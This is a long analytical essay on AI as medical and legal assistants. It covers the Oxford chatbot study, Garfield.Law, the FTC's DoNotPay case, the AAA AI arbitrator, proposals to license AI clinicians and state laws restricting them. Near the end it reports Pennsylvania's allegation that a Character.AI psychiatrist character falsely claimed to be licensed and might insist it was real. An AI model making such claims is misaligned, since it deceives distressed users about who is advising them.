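*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study, tested how people use chatbots for medical advice with no clinician involved. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

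The study appeared in February 2026, but it collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by then. Even so, they did very well when they received the full description and answered alone. The figures show how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Model | Model answering alone | Mentioned in the chat with a user | In the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
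| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Much information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of 30 sampled chats, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots offered about two possible conditions on average, a third of which were right, and users were poor at picking the right one. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

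People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most people chose wrongly. The models working alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache can answer questions that the script didn't cover. The chatbots also mostly let the user lead the conversation. AMIE is designed to interview the patient instead. It did much better in Boston, though a doctor took over after the interview.

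Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with simulated ones. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they found easy differed from those people found easy. Developers who refine a medical AI on simulated patients, as AMIE's developers did, may therefore be fixing the wrong faults.

### Would AI do better without the doctor?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, of the University of Pennsylvania, published a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA with co-authors including Neal and Vinod Khosla. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors, with or without AI assistance, at five "cognitive" tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.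 According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), the viewpoint forecasts that autonomous AI will be ready for some of this work by 2030.

Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, as Medical Economics points out. They stand to gain if medicine moves in this direction, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

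The argument is that AI already matches or beats doctors at these tasks, and that the gap will grow as models improve and doctors who rely on them lose skills. Once AI is consistently better, a doctor who corrects it will do more harm than good. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right. A doctor reviews them and fixes five of the ten mistakes, but also changes ten correct diagnoses, so only 85 are now right. If she had changed only two correct ones, 93 would have been right.

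Even when an AI diagnoses better than a doctor on average, the value of her changes to its diagnoses depends on whether they are right more often than wrong and how serious the mistakes are. For example, catching one case of meningitis that the AI missed can justify a few unnecessary blood tests.

Evidence suggests that doctors use AI badly. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. The ignored warnings at Penda fit this pattern. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also accepts that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat people who have access to the same AI, but adds that studies showing this don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

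Most of this evidence comes from written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that most studies comparing doctors with AI rely on simulated or neatly structured cases, which can't establish safety in real care. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors on cases that included real ones from an emergency department, but somebody had already gathered and written down the facts of those cases.

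The biggest gap in the argument is that "AI alone" in these tests often means an AI given a complete description of the case. Without a doctor, the patient, who usually has less medical knowledge, has to supply that description and act on the answer, and the Oxford study suggests how much can go wrong. An AI that interviewed patients better would reduce the problem, but researchers would have to show this with real patients who don't see a doctor afterwards.

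Evidence about outcomes is also missing. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji sees a reason for caution in medicine's decades of work on quality improvement. He refers to Donabedian's triad, which judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes. Penda's records showed better processes without a clear improvement in outcomes, and an AI could well improve diagnostic accuracy without making patients healthier. The same standard applies to human review, and no large trial has shown that patients do better when a doctor checks a good AI's diagnoses.

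Physical examination is a more practical obstacle. Narang (2026) points out that medical practice depends on things a doctor sees and hears, which text-based tests leave out. Cameras and digital stethoscopes could supply some of this, but until they do, a chatbot cannot hear the whoosh in an infant's chest. The viewpoint covers only cognitive tasks, so this objection doesn't refute it, but examination and reasoning are hard to separate. A doctor decides where to put the stethoscope based on what she suspects, and what she hears changes what she asks next.

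A doctor also has duties after the diagnosis. Njeri referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started him on medication, and he may still need surgery. Someone has to make sure the appointment happens, reconsider the diagnosis if he doesn't improve, and answer to his parents if it was wrong. Software can send the reminders, but it can't be sued or struck off. According to epocrates, liability rules are still written for care supervised by a human, and insurers have no category for paying for care without that supervision.

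## An AI law firm and an AI arbitrator

In May 2025, England's legal regulator authorised a law firm that does its work through AI, relying on the fact that a solicitor who runs the software can be struck off, even though the software can't. The firm, Garfield.Law (also called Garfield AI), helps small businesses collect unpaid debts. Later that year the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private alternatives to court, launched an "AI arbitrator" that drafts decisions in construction disputes. Unlike Garfield, which works for one side, an arbitrator has to be fair to both.

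### From an unpaid invoice to court papers

Suppose a decorator paints a café for £3,000 and the owner never pays. A solicitor might charge too much for the debt to be worth pursuing. Garfield handles debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access To Justice* lists its prices at launch.

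The decorator would start with a "polite chaser" for £2. If the café ignored it, he could pay £7.50 for a letter before action, which follows the County Court's protocol for debts and warns the café that he will sue. For another £50, Garfield would draw up a claim form and the particulars of claim, which explain what the café owes and why, and send them on his behalf. He would have paid the firm £59.50 by then. The system could then guide him up to trial.

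The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield only after examining how it would check its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It would have a conflict if the café were also a client. The system needs the client's approval for each step. This is a good check on the facts, because the decorator knows whether the café paid half the bill in cash. He is less likely to notice a legal mistake, such as a claim that names the café's manager when a limited company owes the debt.

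Garfield also may not propose relevant case law, since language models sometimes invent cases. That restriction probably matters little in a debt claim, which usually depends on whether somebody did the work and got paid. According to Legal Era, the firm's website warns that it won't advise on the merits of a case, and this limit may matter more to clients. If the café refused to pay because the paint was peeling, a good solicitor might tell the decorator to repaint the wall instead of suing, while Garfield could help him bring a well-prepared claim that he was likely to lose.

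The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Utah suspended licensing and discipline for Doctronic's renewals, whereas the SRA kept its ordinary rules and asked whether an AI firm could meet them. The SRA authorised the firm, so the software holds no licence. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, called the decision a significant milestone but considered safeguards essential.

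The SRA based its approval on Garfield's procedures, so the approval is weak evidence about results. Better evidence would be how many of Garfield's claims courts reject as defective, how much of the debt clients recover, and how often a solicitor has to correct a draft. The SRA promised to monitor the firm closely, with more oversight of claims during the launch phase.

It did not specify that a solicitor must read every document before it goes out. If oversight becomes lighter after the launch, the client's approval could be the only check on some claims before they are sent. On the entrustment scale, Garfield would then be at level 3 for the facts, which the client can check, and level 4 for the law, which the client can't.

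### The robot lawyer that no lawyer had tested

DoNotPay sold legal help to Americans by subscription, at one time for $36 every two months. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", which could supposedly sue anyone at the press of a button. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the company with deceiving consumers. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges.

The FTC's *Complaint* says the company promised "ironclad" demand letters tailored to the customer's case. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the owner's email address. The company's website quoted the Los Angeles Times as saying the robot was astonishingly similar to human lawyers, but the line came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

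A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault had to supply only a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply whatever he typed. He received a half-page letter that repeated his phrase, demanded money and warned of a costly judgment. A lawyer would have asked when the assault happened, who saw it and how badly he was hurt. Customers with contract disputes complained that the service never asked for relevant information and produced documents they couldn't use.

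The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It said the company's employees hadn't checked the quality of the documents and advice that most of those features produced, and that the company hadn't hired any lawyers to do so. It also alleged that none of DoNotPay's technology, including its link to OpenAI's ChatGPT, had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law.

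The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, roughly what 900 subscribers would pay in a year at $36 every two months. The company also had to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case. For 20 years, it may not claim that its service works like a lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which means tests or studies conducted objectively by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. The order covers claims about any professional service, including medicine.

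The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the FTC to require audits before and after a product's release, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be wrong. The FTC refused both requests in its replies, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), arguing that the evidence requirement was enough. This made sense in a case about deceptive advertising, but a company could still comply by making modest claims about a bad product.

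The FTC also acted late, as DoNotPay had offered subscriptions since 2019. The State Bar of California was investigating DoNotPay for practising law without a licence. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised the bar that the company would stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but it kept doing so. The SRA questioned Garfield's owners before the firm opened, so it didn't have to rely on clients to discover the faults.

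### How the AI arbitrator drafts an award

In arbitration, the parties let a private decision-maker settle their dispute and usually agree to be bound by the decision, called an award. The AI arbitrator initially took only two-party construction cases without live witnesses, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

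Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra work on a warehouse, and the owner replies that she never ordered it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, set out the procedure:

1. The builder files his claim and pays $2,500. The owner has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If she refuses, he gets his money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it.
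2. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI extracts the claims and summarises the documents, and each side confirms or corrects the summaries of its own material.
3. The software picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. He has to disclose any connection with the parties, and the AAA replaces him if either side objects that he is biased.
4. The AI summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment.
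5. The arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues. The AI then analyses each issue, he gives feedback, and it drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, then signs and issues the award.

The second step is a valuable safeguard, because the builder will protest if the AI's summary leaves out the email in which the owner asked for the work. But it only confirms that the AI has summarized each side's submissions accurately. The AI could still reason badly from an accurate summary when it analyzes the issues and drafts the award, and the parties never see either document.

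The AAA claims that the process is 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper than its usual one. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes these figures to early testing, and the AAA's product page doesn't give the number of cases behind them. If they come from only a few simple disputes, they are weak evidence of the savings to expect in later cases.

The service has expanded anyway. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which lets one party upload its side of a construction dispute and get a simulated decision. The decision could persuade a stubborn builder to settle, but it may be too favorable to him if he leaves out the owner's best evidence.

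The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has since opened its AI arbitrator to commercial cases. It had trained the original system on more than 1,500 construction awards, so success in construction cases is limited evidence that the system can handle, say, a software contract dispute. According to the AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the platform accepts only claims for money and doesn't offer binding arbitration in California.

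### Why an arbitrator needs both kinds of trust

The arbitrator in the warehouse case needs a professional's competence. If the contract requires written orders for extra work, he has to know whether the owner's spoken request could still count. He also needs a moderator's impartiality because he owes the builder and the owner the same fair hearing, whereas Garfield's solicitors can openly want the decorator to win.

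The loser finds it hard to tell incompetence from bias. If the award ignores the clause about written orders, the owner can't tell whether the arbitrator missed it or tends to favour builders. An incompetent arbitrator will therefore look biased even if he isn't, and a written explanation matters more to the loser than to the winner.

An AI has no personal ties to the building trade, which is a real advantage, but it can still be biased. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, warns that the awards used to train the system contain past human biases, which it could entrench. If arbitrators used to believe contractors more readily than homeowners, the AI's drafts might also favor contractors' accounts.

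As with the charity facilitators, a human who reviews one case at a time would probably miss this kind of bias. To detect it, the AAA would have to compare outcomes across many cases. Its platform now records whether a party is a homeowner, so the AAA could start by comparing outcomes for homeowners with those for other parties.

The software also chooses the person who will review its work, which is odd. There is no sign that it tends to choose arbitrators who make few changes, and the parties can object to a biased one, but choosing at random from the qualified arbitrators would remove the doubt.

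### What a human signature is worth

Both Garfield and the AAA rely on a human who answers for the AI's work. A sceptic could object that this person only signs it, and Garfield's prices give the objection some support. If a solicitor's time costs Garfield £100 an hour, the £7.50 fee for a letter covers four and a half minutes of it and the £50 fee for a claim covers half an hour, with nothing left for the firm's other costs.

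In half an hour, a solicitor can compare the claim with the invoice, confirm that it names the right company and check whether the deadline for suing has passed, but she won't discover that the decorator has kept quiet about the peeling paint. If she reads only a sample of claims, she will find common faults but may miss rare ones. If 2% of claims name the wrong defendant and she reads 50 at random, she has a 36% chance of seeing no such mistake. She would have to read about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%.

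Even so, the decorator benefits from having a solicitor who has never opened his file. If Garfield ruins his claim, he can pursue a firm that has to be insured, and the solicitor can't blame the software. Because she answers for all its output, as no lawyer did for DoNotPay's, she has a strong reason to test the system, restrict what it may do and stop it when it goes wrong.

The right to sue is worth less to a client with a small claim, because a negligence case over a lost £3,000 could cost more than it recovers. Professional discipline may protect such clients better, since a regulator can act on a hundred small complaints about the same fault even if none is worth taking to court.

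The human arbitrator can check much more than Garfield's solicitor can, but the parties have fewer ways to hold him to account. There are no witnesses, and the AAA's rules limit both him and the AI to what the parties submitted, so he can read everything the AI used. Unlike Utah's doctors, he doesn't depend on the AI to gather the facts.

He may not read it all, however. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the $2,500 fee covers his pay and the AAA's costs. If he received $1,500 and usually charged $300 an hour, that would pay for five hours. He could read a short contract and some emails in that time, but he might not work out his own answer before looking at the AI's. Er wants the arbitrator to edit the draft actively and not become a "passive endorser" of it. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* pointed out that the AAA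 had not published firm guidance on how thoroughly arbitrators should review the draft.

The AAA trains these arbitrators to review AI analyses, and its software requires them to give feedback on the key issues before they decide how much to award. But the July release notes list a fault, since corrected, that let arbitrators move on without finishing that feedback. Another fault that remained could make a case page wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement. An arbitrator who didn't go back to the documents might miss the error and think the builder had hardly argued his case.

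In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) promises that accountability "stays human". Yet under its rules, the parties agree that neither the human arbitrator nor the AAA can be held liable for anything connected with the arbitration. After signing the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

Arbitrators normally have this kind of protection, as judges do, because otherwise every loser could sue the person who decided the case. The argument is weaker for the AAA, which supplies the software that drafts the award. A firm that sold an arbitrator faulty drafting software would have no obvious claim to a judge's immunity.

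The loser may still ask a court to set the award aside. Er expects some to argue that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to the AI. That risk gives the arbitrator a reason to do the work properly, but a loser would struggle to prove that he hadn't, because she never sees the AI's draft and has agreed not to call him or the AAA's staff to testify. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know, in each case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA could tell them by releasing the draft with the signed award.

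## Proposals to license AI clinicians, and laws against them

England's legal regulator could authorise Garfield under its ordinary rules because human solicitors answer for the firm's work. An AI that treats patients by itself has no such route in the United States, because state laws allow only licensed people to practise medicine. Utah has worked around this for now by promising not to enforce some of its rules. Several groups propose a permanent route, while other states have passed laws to keep AI out of particular jobs. By the end of March 2026, 43 states had introduced more than 250 bills on AI and health care, according to Manatt's *The Six AI Policy Issues From Q1 That Matter Most* (2026).

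### Four ways to authorise the same AI

Suppose a company builds an AI that manages blood pressure drugs. For a patient taking lisinopril, the AI reads the blood pressure measurements he takes at home, orders blood tests, and raises or lowers his dose, which Doctronic's system in Utah is not allowed to do. Too low a dose leaves him at higher risk of a stroke, and too high a dose can make him faint. If his kidneys are weak, lisinopril can also raise his blood potassium to a dangerous level, possibly without symptoms.

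Four recent proposals would handle this AI differently. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Eric Bressman and three colleagues, suggests licensing AI systems much as states license clinicians. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would license the company instead. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, published a framework for authorising an AI to perform a particular function. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health published its own framework the same month.

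| | Bressman and colleagues | Cicero Institute | AMA | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets permission | An AI system | A company | A clinical function | Specific clinical activities |
| Evidence | Examinations, then a supervised pilot | Performance at least as good as a prudent human's | Stricter if failure would do more harm | Stronger for a wider scope |
| Supervision | Varies with the function | A clinician, unless the licence is for full autonomy | The hospital or clinic decides how much | Physician oversight at every level |
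| Who pays for harm | Clinician and hospital for riskier work, developer for more autonomous work | The company, with a cap on some damages | Depends on who could have prevented it | No rule announced yet |

### Examinations and a residency

The FDA already regulates some medical software as a device. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, Bressman and colleagues think device regulation works best for a tool that one manufacturer built for a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A blood pressure AI might run on one company's language model, which a second company has fine-tuned and a third has extended with plug-ins. It is unclear which company would have to answer to the FDA.

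Their alternative is modelled on the licensing of doctors, which grew out of late nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and uneven training. The AI would first sit "national board examinations" on the skills it is supposed to have, then serve a "residency", a supervised pilot at an accredited health system. It would then receive a licence defining its scope of practice, including how much autonomy it had. The licence might cover adults already diagnosed with high blood pressure but exclude pregnant women.

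The residency is the most valuable part of this design. The Oxford study of chatbots showed why good results on written cases aren't enough. An examination might list the driver's readings, but in a residency the AI would also have to find out that he takes them straight after climbing the stairs.

Each hospital would also decide which of the tasks allowed by the licence its AI could do. A committee might let the AI adjust doses but not add new drugs, and could switch it off if patients' outcomes fell below a set threshold. These local checks make sense because an AI that worked well in Boston may have problems in a rural hospital where blood tests take three days.

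The licensing body would rerun updated tests every year. Yearly testing may be enough for a doctor, whose habits change slowly, but a developer can replace the model behind an AI clinician overnight. The new version could treat patients for most of a year before its next test, so the body should also require a test after every major update.

Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal digital licensing board. Failing that, they suggest that the FDA could assess systems before they reach the market, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. A board could put the AI on probation, require a patch, or suspend its licence, and a public database would list the disciplined models.

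A licensing board would find it harder to decide to suspend an AI clinician than a human doctor, whose patients can usually see other doctors. If an AI managed 100,000 people's blood pressure, suspending it would leave all of them without their clinician on the same day, and some might stop taking their pills. A board might therefore hesitate even when it had good grounds to act.

### A licence for the company

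The Cicero Institute's bill addresses part of this problem by requiring every company to have a plan for closing down, including moving its patients' records elsewhere within 72 hours. Its main idea is to treat the company that runs the AI as a new type of health care provider. The institute posted version 2.1 in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, describes its main terms. The August version, Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), has the same main terms and sets out the procedure in detail:

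1. The company applies with proof of malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, and the name of a physician who will serve as its medical director.
2. The state has 30 days to ask for anything missing, then 90 days to decide. It can take another 30 days if the company's data collection needs an ethics review.
3. A successful company gets a provisional licence, normally for two years. The state may limit where it operates and how many patients it treats, or require doctors to confirm a certain number of its decisions first.
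4. The state grants a full licence if the AI performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human in the same or a similar specialty. A company that can clearly show this sooner may ask to convert early.

If the state misses its deadline, the company gets a provisional licence automatically once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. This licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first. So the AI could manage the driver's lisinopril for three months without any official having judged the evidence for the AI.

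The deadline is meant to address a reasonable worry that officials could block an application by ignoring it. But an agency with as many proposals to review as Utah's could miss deadlines without ill will. Letting the company ask a court to order a decision would be safer.

The human standard is a good one in principle, since a regulator that demanded perfection would never license anybody, but the choice of measure matters. Suppose doctors bring blood pressure under control in 60% of their patients and the AI does so in 68%, partly by prescribing higher doses. The AI would pass on that measure even if more of its patients over 80 fainted and broke a hip. The bill allows the state to consider subgroups and real outcomes when it sets benchmarks, but doesn't require it to.

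The bill also lets a company exceed the limits on a new AI for some patients. The company may treat people outside its permitted area or above its patient cap if they consent and have a "high need", which includes having several chronic illnesses, living in an area short of doctors, or being unable to get a timely appointment. These patients may have the most to gain from the AI, but a wrong dose is also most dangerous for them. A physician must refer them or confirm that they qualify, which is a problem for patients who can't find a physician.

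The scale has a larger gap at the bottom. An AI that only suggests options to a patient needs no licence if the patient's condition is chronic and not critical. So the company could stop issuing prescriptions and instead tell the driver to "consider" taking two tablets where he used to take one. If he has a 90-day supply at home, he can follow that advice at once, with the same effect on his potassium as a prescription for the higher dose.

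### The advisory board

A nine-member board would advise the state official who runs the scheme. Four members would be clinicians, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration. The governor would appoint the members and could remove them at any time.

The official makes most decisions alone, but needs approval from at least six of the board's nine members for any general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI companies may do. The official must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. A rule that gives AI companies more freedom needs no such vote. No other licensing board could restrict the service, so a medical board that thought the AI was harming patients could only complain.

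The institute's reason for the six votes is that existing professions might otherwise use safety rules to keep out competitors. But early on, the state may have very little evidence of any kind. If an AI seriously harms one patient in 500, there is a 61% chance that a trial with 250 patients will include no such case. An official who wanted to limit the AI after a trial like that would have no cases of serious harm from it to show the board.

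The company also holds most of the data. It must keep a record of each version of its software for two years, so that investigators can reconstruct why it made a decision. This is valuable, and few hospitals could do the same for a doctor's reasoning. But the bill exempts components the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. If the blood pressure AI uses a language model rented from another company, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it chose the dose.

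### Authority that has to be earned

The AMA's framework starts from the task. As Kallur summarises it for the National Law Review, a hospital or clinic should ask four questions before it lets an AI act:

- What clinical function does the AI perform, and for which patients?
- What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under what conditions?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

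The central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A hospital might first have a doctor approve every dose change the blood pressure AI proposes. After a year of good results, the hospital might let the AI make small changes alone but still require a doctor to approve any new drug. If a software update made the results worse, the hospital would withdraw that permission. Hospitals entrust tasks to trainees in a similar way.

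The framework also uses the word "licensure", but according to a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic, this is "not licensure to practice medicine". The AI would get permission to do only a defined job. That avoids one danger of a broad licence: a company with a good record on blood pressure might use the licence to move into heart failure.

The framework is voluntary and creates no regulator to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A careful hospital could use it to run an excellent trial, but a hospital that wanted to save money could answer the same four questions leniently. The framework also does little for patients who buy the service directly from the company, because no hospital is involved to ask the questions.

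Abu Dhabi's version would be overseen by a regulator, the emirate's Department of Health. According to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026), which carries a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, the department would assess an AI for each activity it is meant to perform and require stronger evidence for a wider scope. It might therefore ask for one trial before the AI could adjust doses for people like the driver, and a larger one before it could also diagnose high blood pressure. Physicians would oversee the AI and remain accountable at every level, and the AI would have to refer patients to them when necessary.

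It seems obvious that more scope should require more evidence, but Utah didn't apply this principle very strictly to the long list of drugs in Doctronic's pilot. It will be hard to judge whether Abu Dhabi does better until the department publishes its standards, which will define the activities, the evidence for each stage and the pass marks. A developer can't design a proper trial without these standards.

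### Who pays for a wrong dose

If the AI doubled the driver's lisinopril although his kidneys were failing, and he ended up in intensive care, the AMA's liability brief of October 2026 would divide responsibility by who had the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. According to Nonalgorithmic, developers would be responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can "meaningfully exercise".

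So if the AI had the driver's kidney results but didn't take them into account, the developer should pay. If the AI didn't have the results because the hospital never connected it to the laboratory, the hospital should pay. If the AI warned that the dose looked unsafe and a doctor approved it anyway, the doctor should pay, unless the hospital gave her 200 approvals to get through that morning. The AMA argues that doctors can't be expected to prevent AI from causing harm when so much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

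A contract can undo this division. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's legal costs and damages, so a developer could use one to make its customers pay for the developer's mistakes. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. That seems right, because a developer that never pays for its errors has less reason to look for them.

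Bressman and colleagues would divide liability according to the AI's autonomy. The supervising clinician and her institution would be liable for higher-risk functions and for work done under a restricted licence, while developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. This is simpler, but it could give a developer a reason to keep a nominal supervisor, such as a doctor who glances at each prescription and is then liable for software she can't inspect.

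An AMA attorney quoted by Medical Economics described a prevailing feeling that physicians who use AI are ultimately responsible for its results. In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient.

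The second half of that policy is easier to defend than the first. A doctor shouldn't lose a lawsuit merely because she disagreed with a computer's advice. But clinicians at Penda Health often ignored valid warnings, and full protection would shield doctors in those cases too. Courts could instead ask what a careful doctor would have done with the warning, which is roughly how they judge a doctor's response to a laboratory result.

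Under the Cicero bill, the driver would sue the company, and he wouldn't need to work out which of three parties was at fault. That helps him, but while the company is in its trial period, the bill caps what it must pay in non-economic damages, which cover losses such as pain and disability. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct. Suppose his future care costs $300,000, a court values his suffering at $600,000, and the state has set the cap at $250,000. He would get $550,000 of his $900,000. The cap most affects retired people and children, who have no wages to lose and so can claim less in economic damages, which are uncapped.

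The insurance coverage may also be too low. Under the bill, it should match a human specialist's and take account of the number of patients, with $1 million per incident and $3 million in total given as an example. A doctor rarely makes the same mistake with 60 patients in a week, but faulty software could. If each patient had a claim worth $200,000, the total would be $12 million, and the example policy, with its $3 million limit, would pay a quarter.

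The company's medical director would oversee the AI's safety but, unlike Garfield's solicitors, wouldn't automatically be liable for its outputs. Nonalgorithmic objects that the Cicero licence binds a company and shields the only physician involved, whereas a physician's licence binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. The bill would be stronger if the medical director could lose her licence for approving an AI she knew to be unsafe.

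### Laws that reserve the work for people

Illinois has taken the opposite approach for therapy. A law it passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, within limits, to help with notes and records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist would, or issue a treatment plan without a licensed professional's approval. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

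Because the law bans this use of AI outright, even an AI that had outperformed therapists in ten large trials could not treat a client in Illinois unless the legislature changed the law. The case for such a strict rule is stronger in therapy than in blood pressure treatment, where a blood test can show that a dose was wrong. No comparable test can show that a chatbot has spent three months agreeing with a depressed man's worst thoughts about himself.

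The ban may also push people towards something worse than the carefully tested therapy programs it keeps out of Illinois. A man there who can't afford a therapist can still talk to a general chatbot about his marriage, and the company that runs it has a good chance of staying outside the law as long as it doesn't offer the chatbot as therapy.

Nevada and Utah have also passed laws on AI in mental health, and Texas and Utah have passed laws on AI in clinical care more generally, according to an AMA issue brief. Texas's SB 1188 lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis and treatment, but they must tell patients they are using it and personally review everything it produces before making a decision, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

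In Texas, then, a doctor would have to check every change to the driver's dose, however good the AI's record was. On the entrustment scale, the AI could reach level 3 but never level 4. The rule is easy to understand and keeps one person clearly responsible. But as with other human review, the doctor may stop reading closely after 500 sensible suggestions in a row.

California is considering a measure similar to Illinois's. SB 903 would set rules for the use of AI in psychotherapy. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting the April 2026 version of the bill if legislators amended it.

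### Professional titles and the Pennsylvania case

A narrower kind of law lets AI give advice but not call itself a doctor. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI companies from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply a licensed health professional is behind the system. Laws like this are easy to justify, because a title is a sign to patients that someone has checked the holder's training and can revoke the licence.

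The two sides can probably agree that an AI shouldn't claim a title it doesn't hold. The Cicero bill would also punish anyone who falsely claimed to hold its new licence. Before treating the driver, a fully autonomous AI would have to tell him that it is an AI without routine human oversight and get him to acknowledge this. But an AI that identifies itself accurately can still give him bad advice, such as the wrong dose.

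In 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State and State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies to enforce the state's medical licensing law. The company's service, Character.AI, lets people create fictional characters and talk to them. The state alleges that a character presented as a psychiatrist told an investigator that it was licensed in Pennsylvania. It has asked a state court to stop the company's chatbots from practising medicine unlawfully. The company has said that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers to make this clear.

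It is hard to decide how much a disclaimer should count. Most people who talk to a pirate character on the site know it isn't real. But a user in distress may believe a psychiatrist character that gives consistent, sympathetic answers, especially if it insists it is real whenever the user asks. A notice at the top of the screen offers little protection if the character contradicts it two messages later.

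The case also shows why licensing boards are poorly equipped to regulate AI. A board's main power over a doctor is to suspend her licence. Character Technologies has no medical licence, so the state had to go to court. The Cicero bill would give regulators a licence to revoke, although a company that only wanted to entertain people would have no reason to apply for one.

### Access, safety and doctors' incomes

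The best argument for licensing AI is that many patients currently have no doctor. If the driver is one of them, his blood pressure may go untreated for years, which could easily be worse for him than an AI that sometimes chooses the wrong dose. The Cicero Institute also says in its summary of the bill that consumer apps already reach patients without any oversight. A licence would at least bring some of these apps under rules on insurance, reporting and safety.

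This argument is strong for conditions that are common, easy to measure and often untreated, such as high blood pressure. It is weaker if the AI depends on doctors to take over when something goes wrong. If the driver's potassium is dangerously high, he needs a hospital and then someone to find out why his kidneys are failing. If he has no doctor, an AI that tells him to see one has given him only part of the help he needs, so a state that licenses an AI for underserved areas should ask who will treat the patients it refers.

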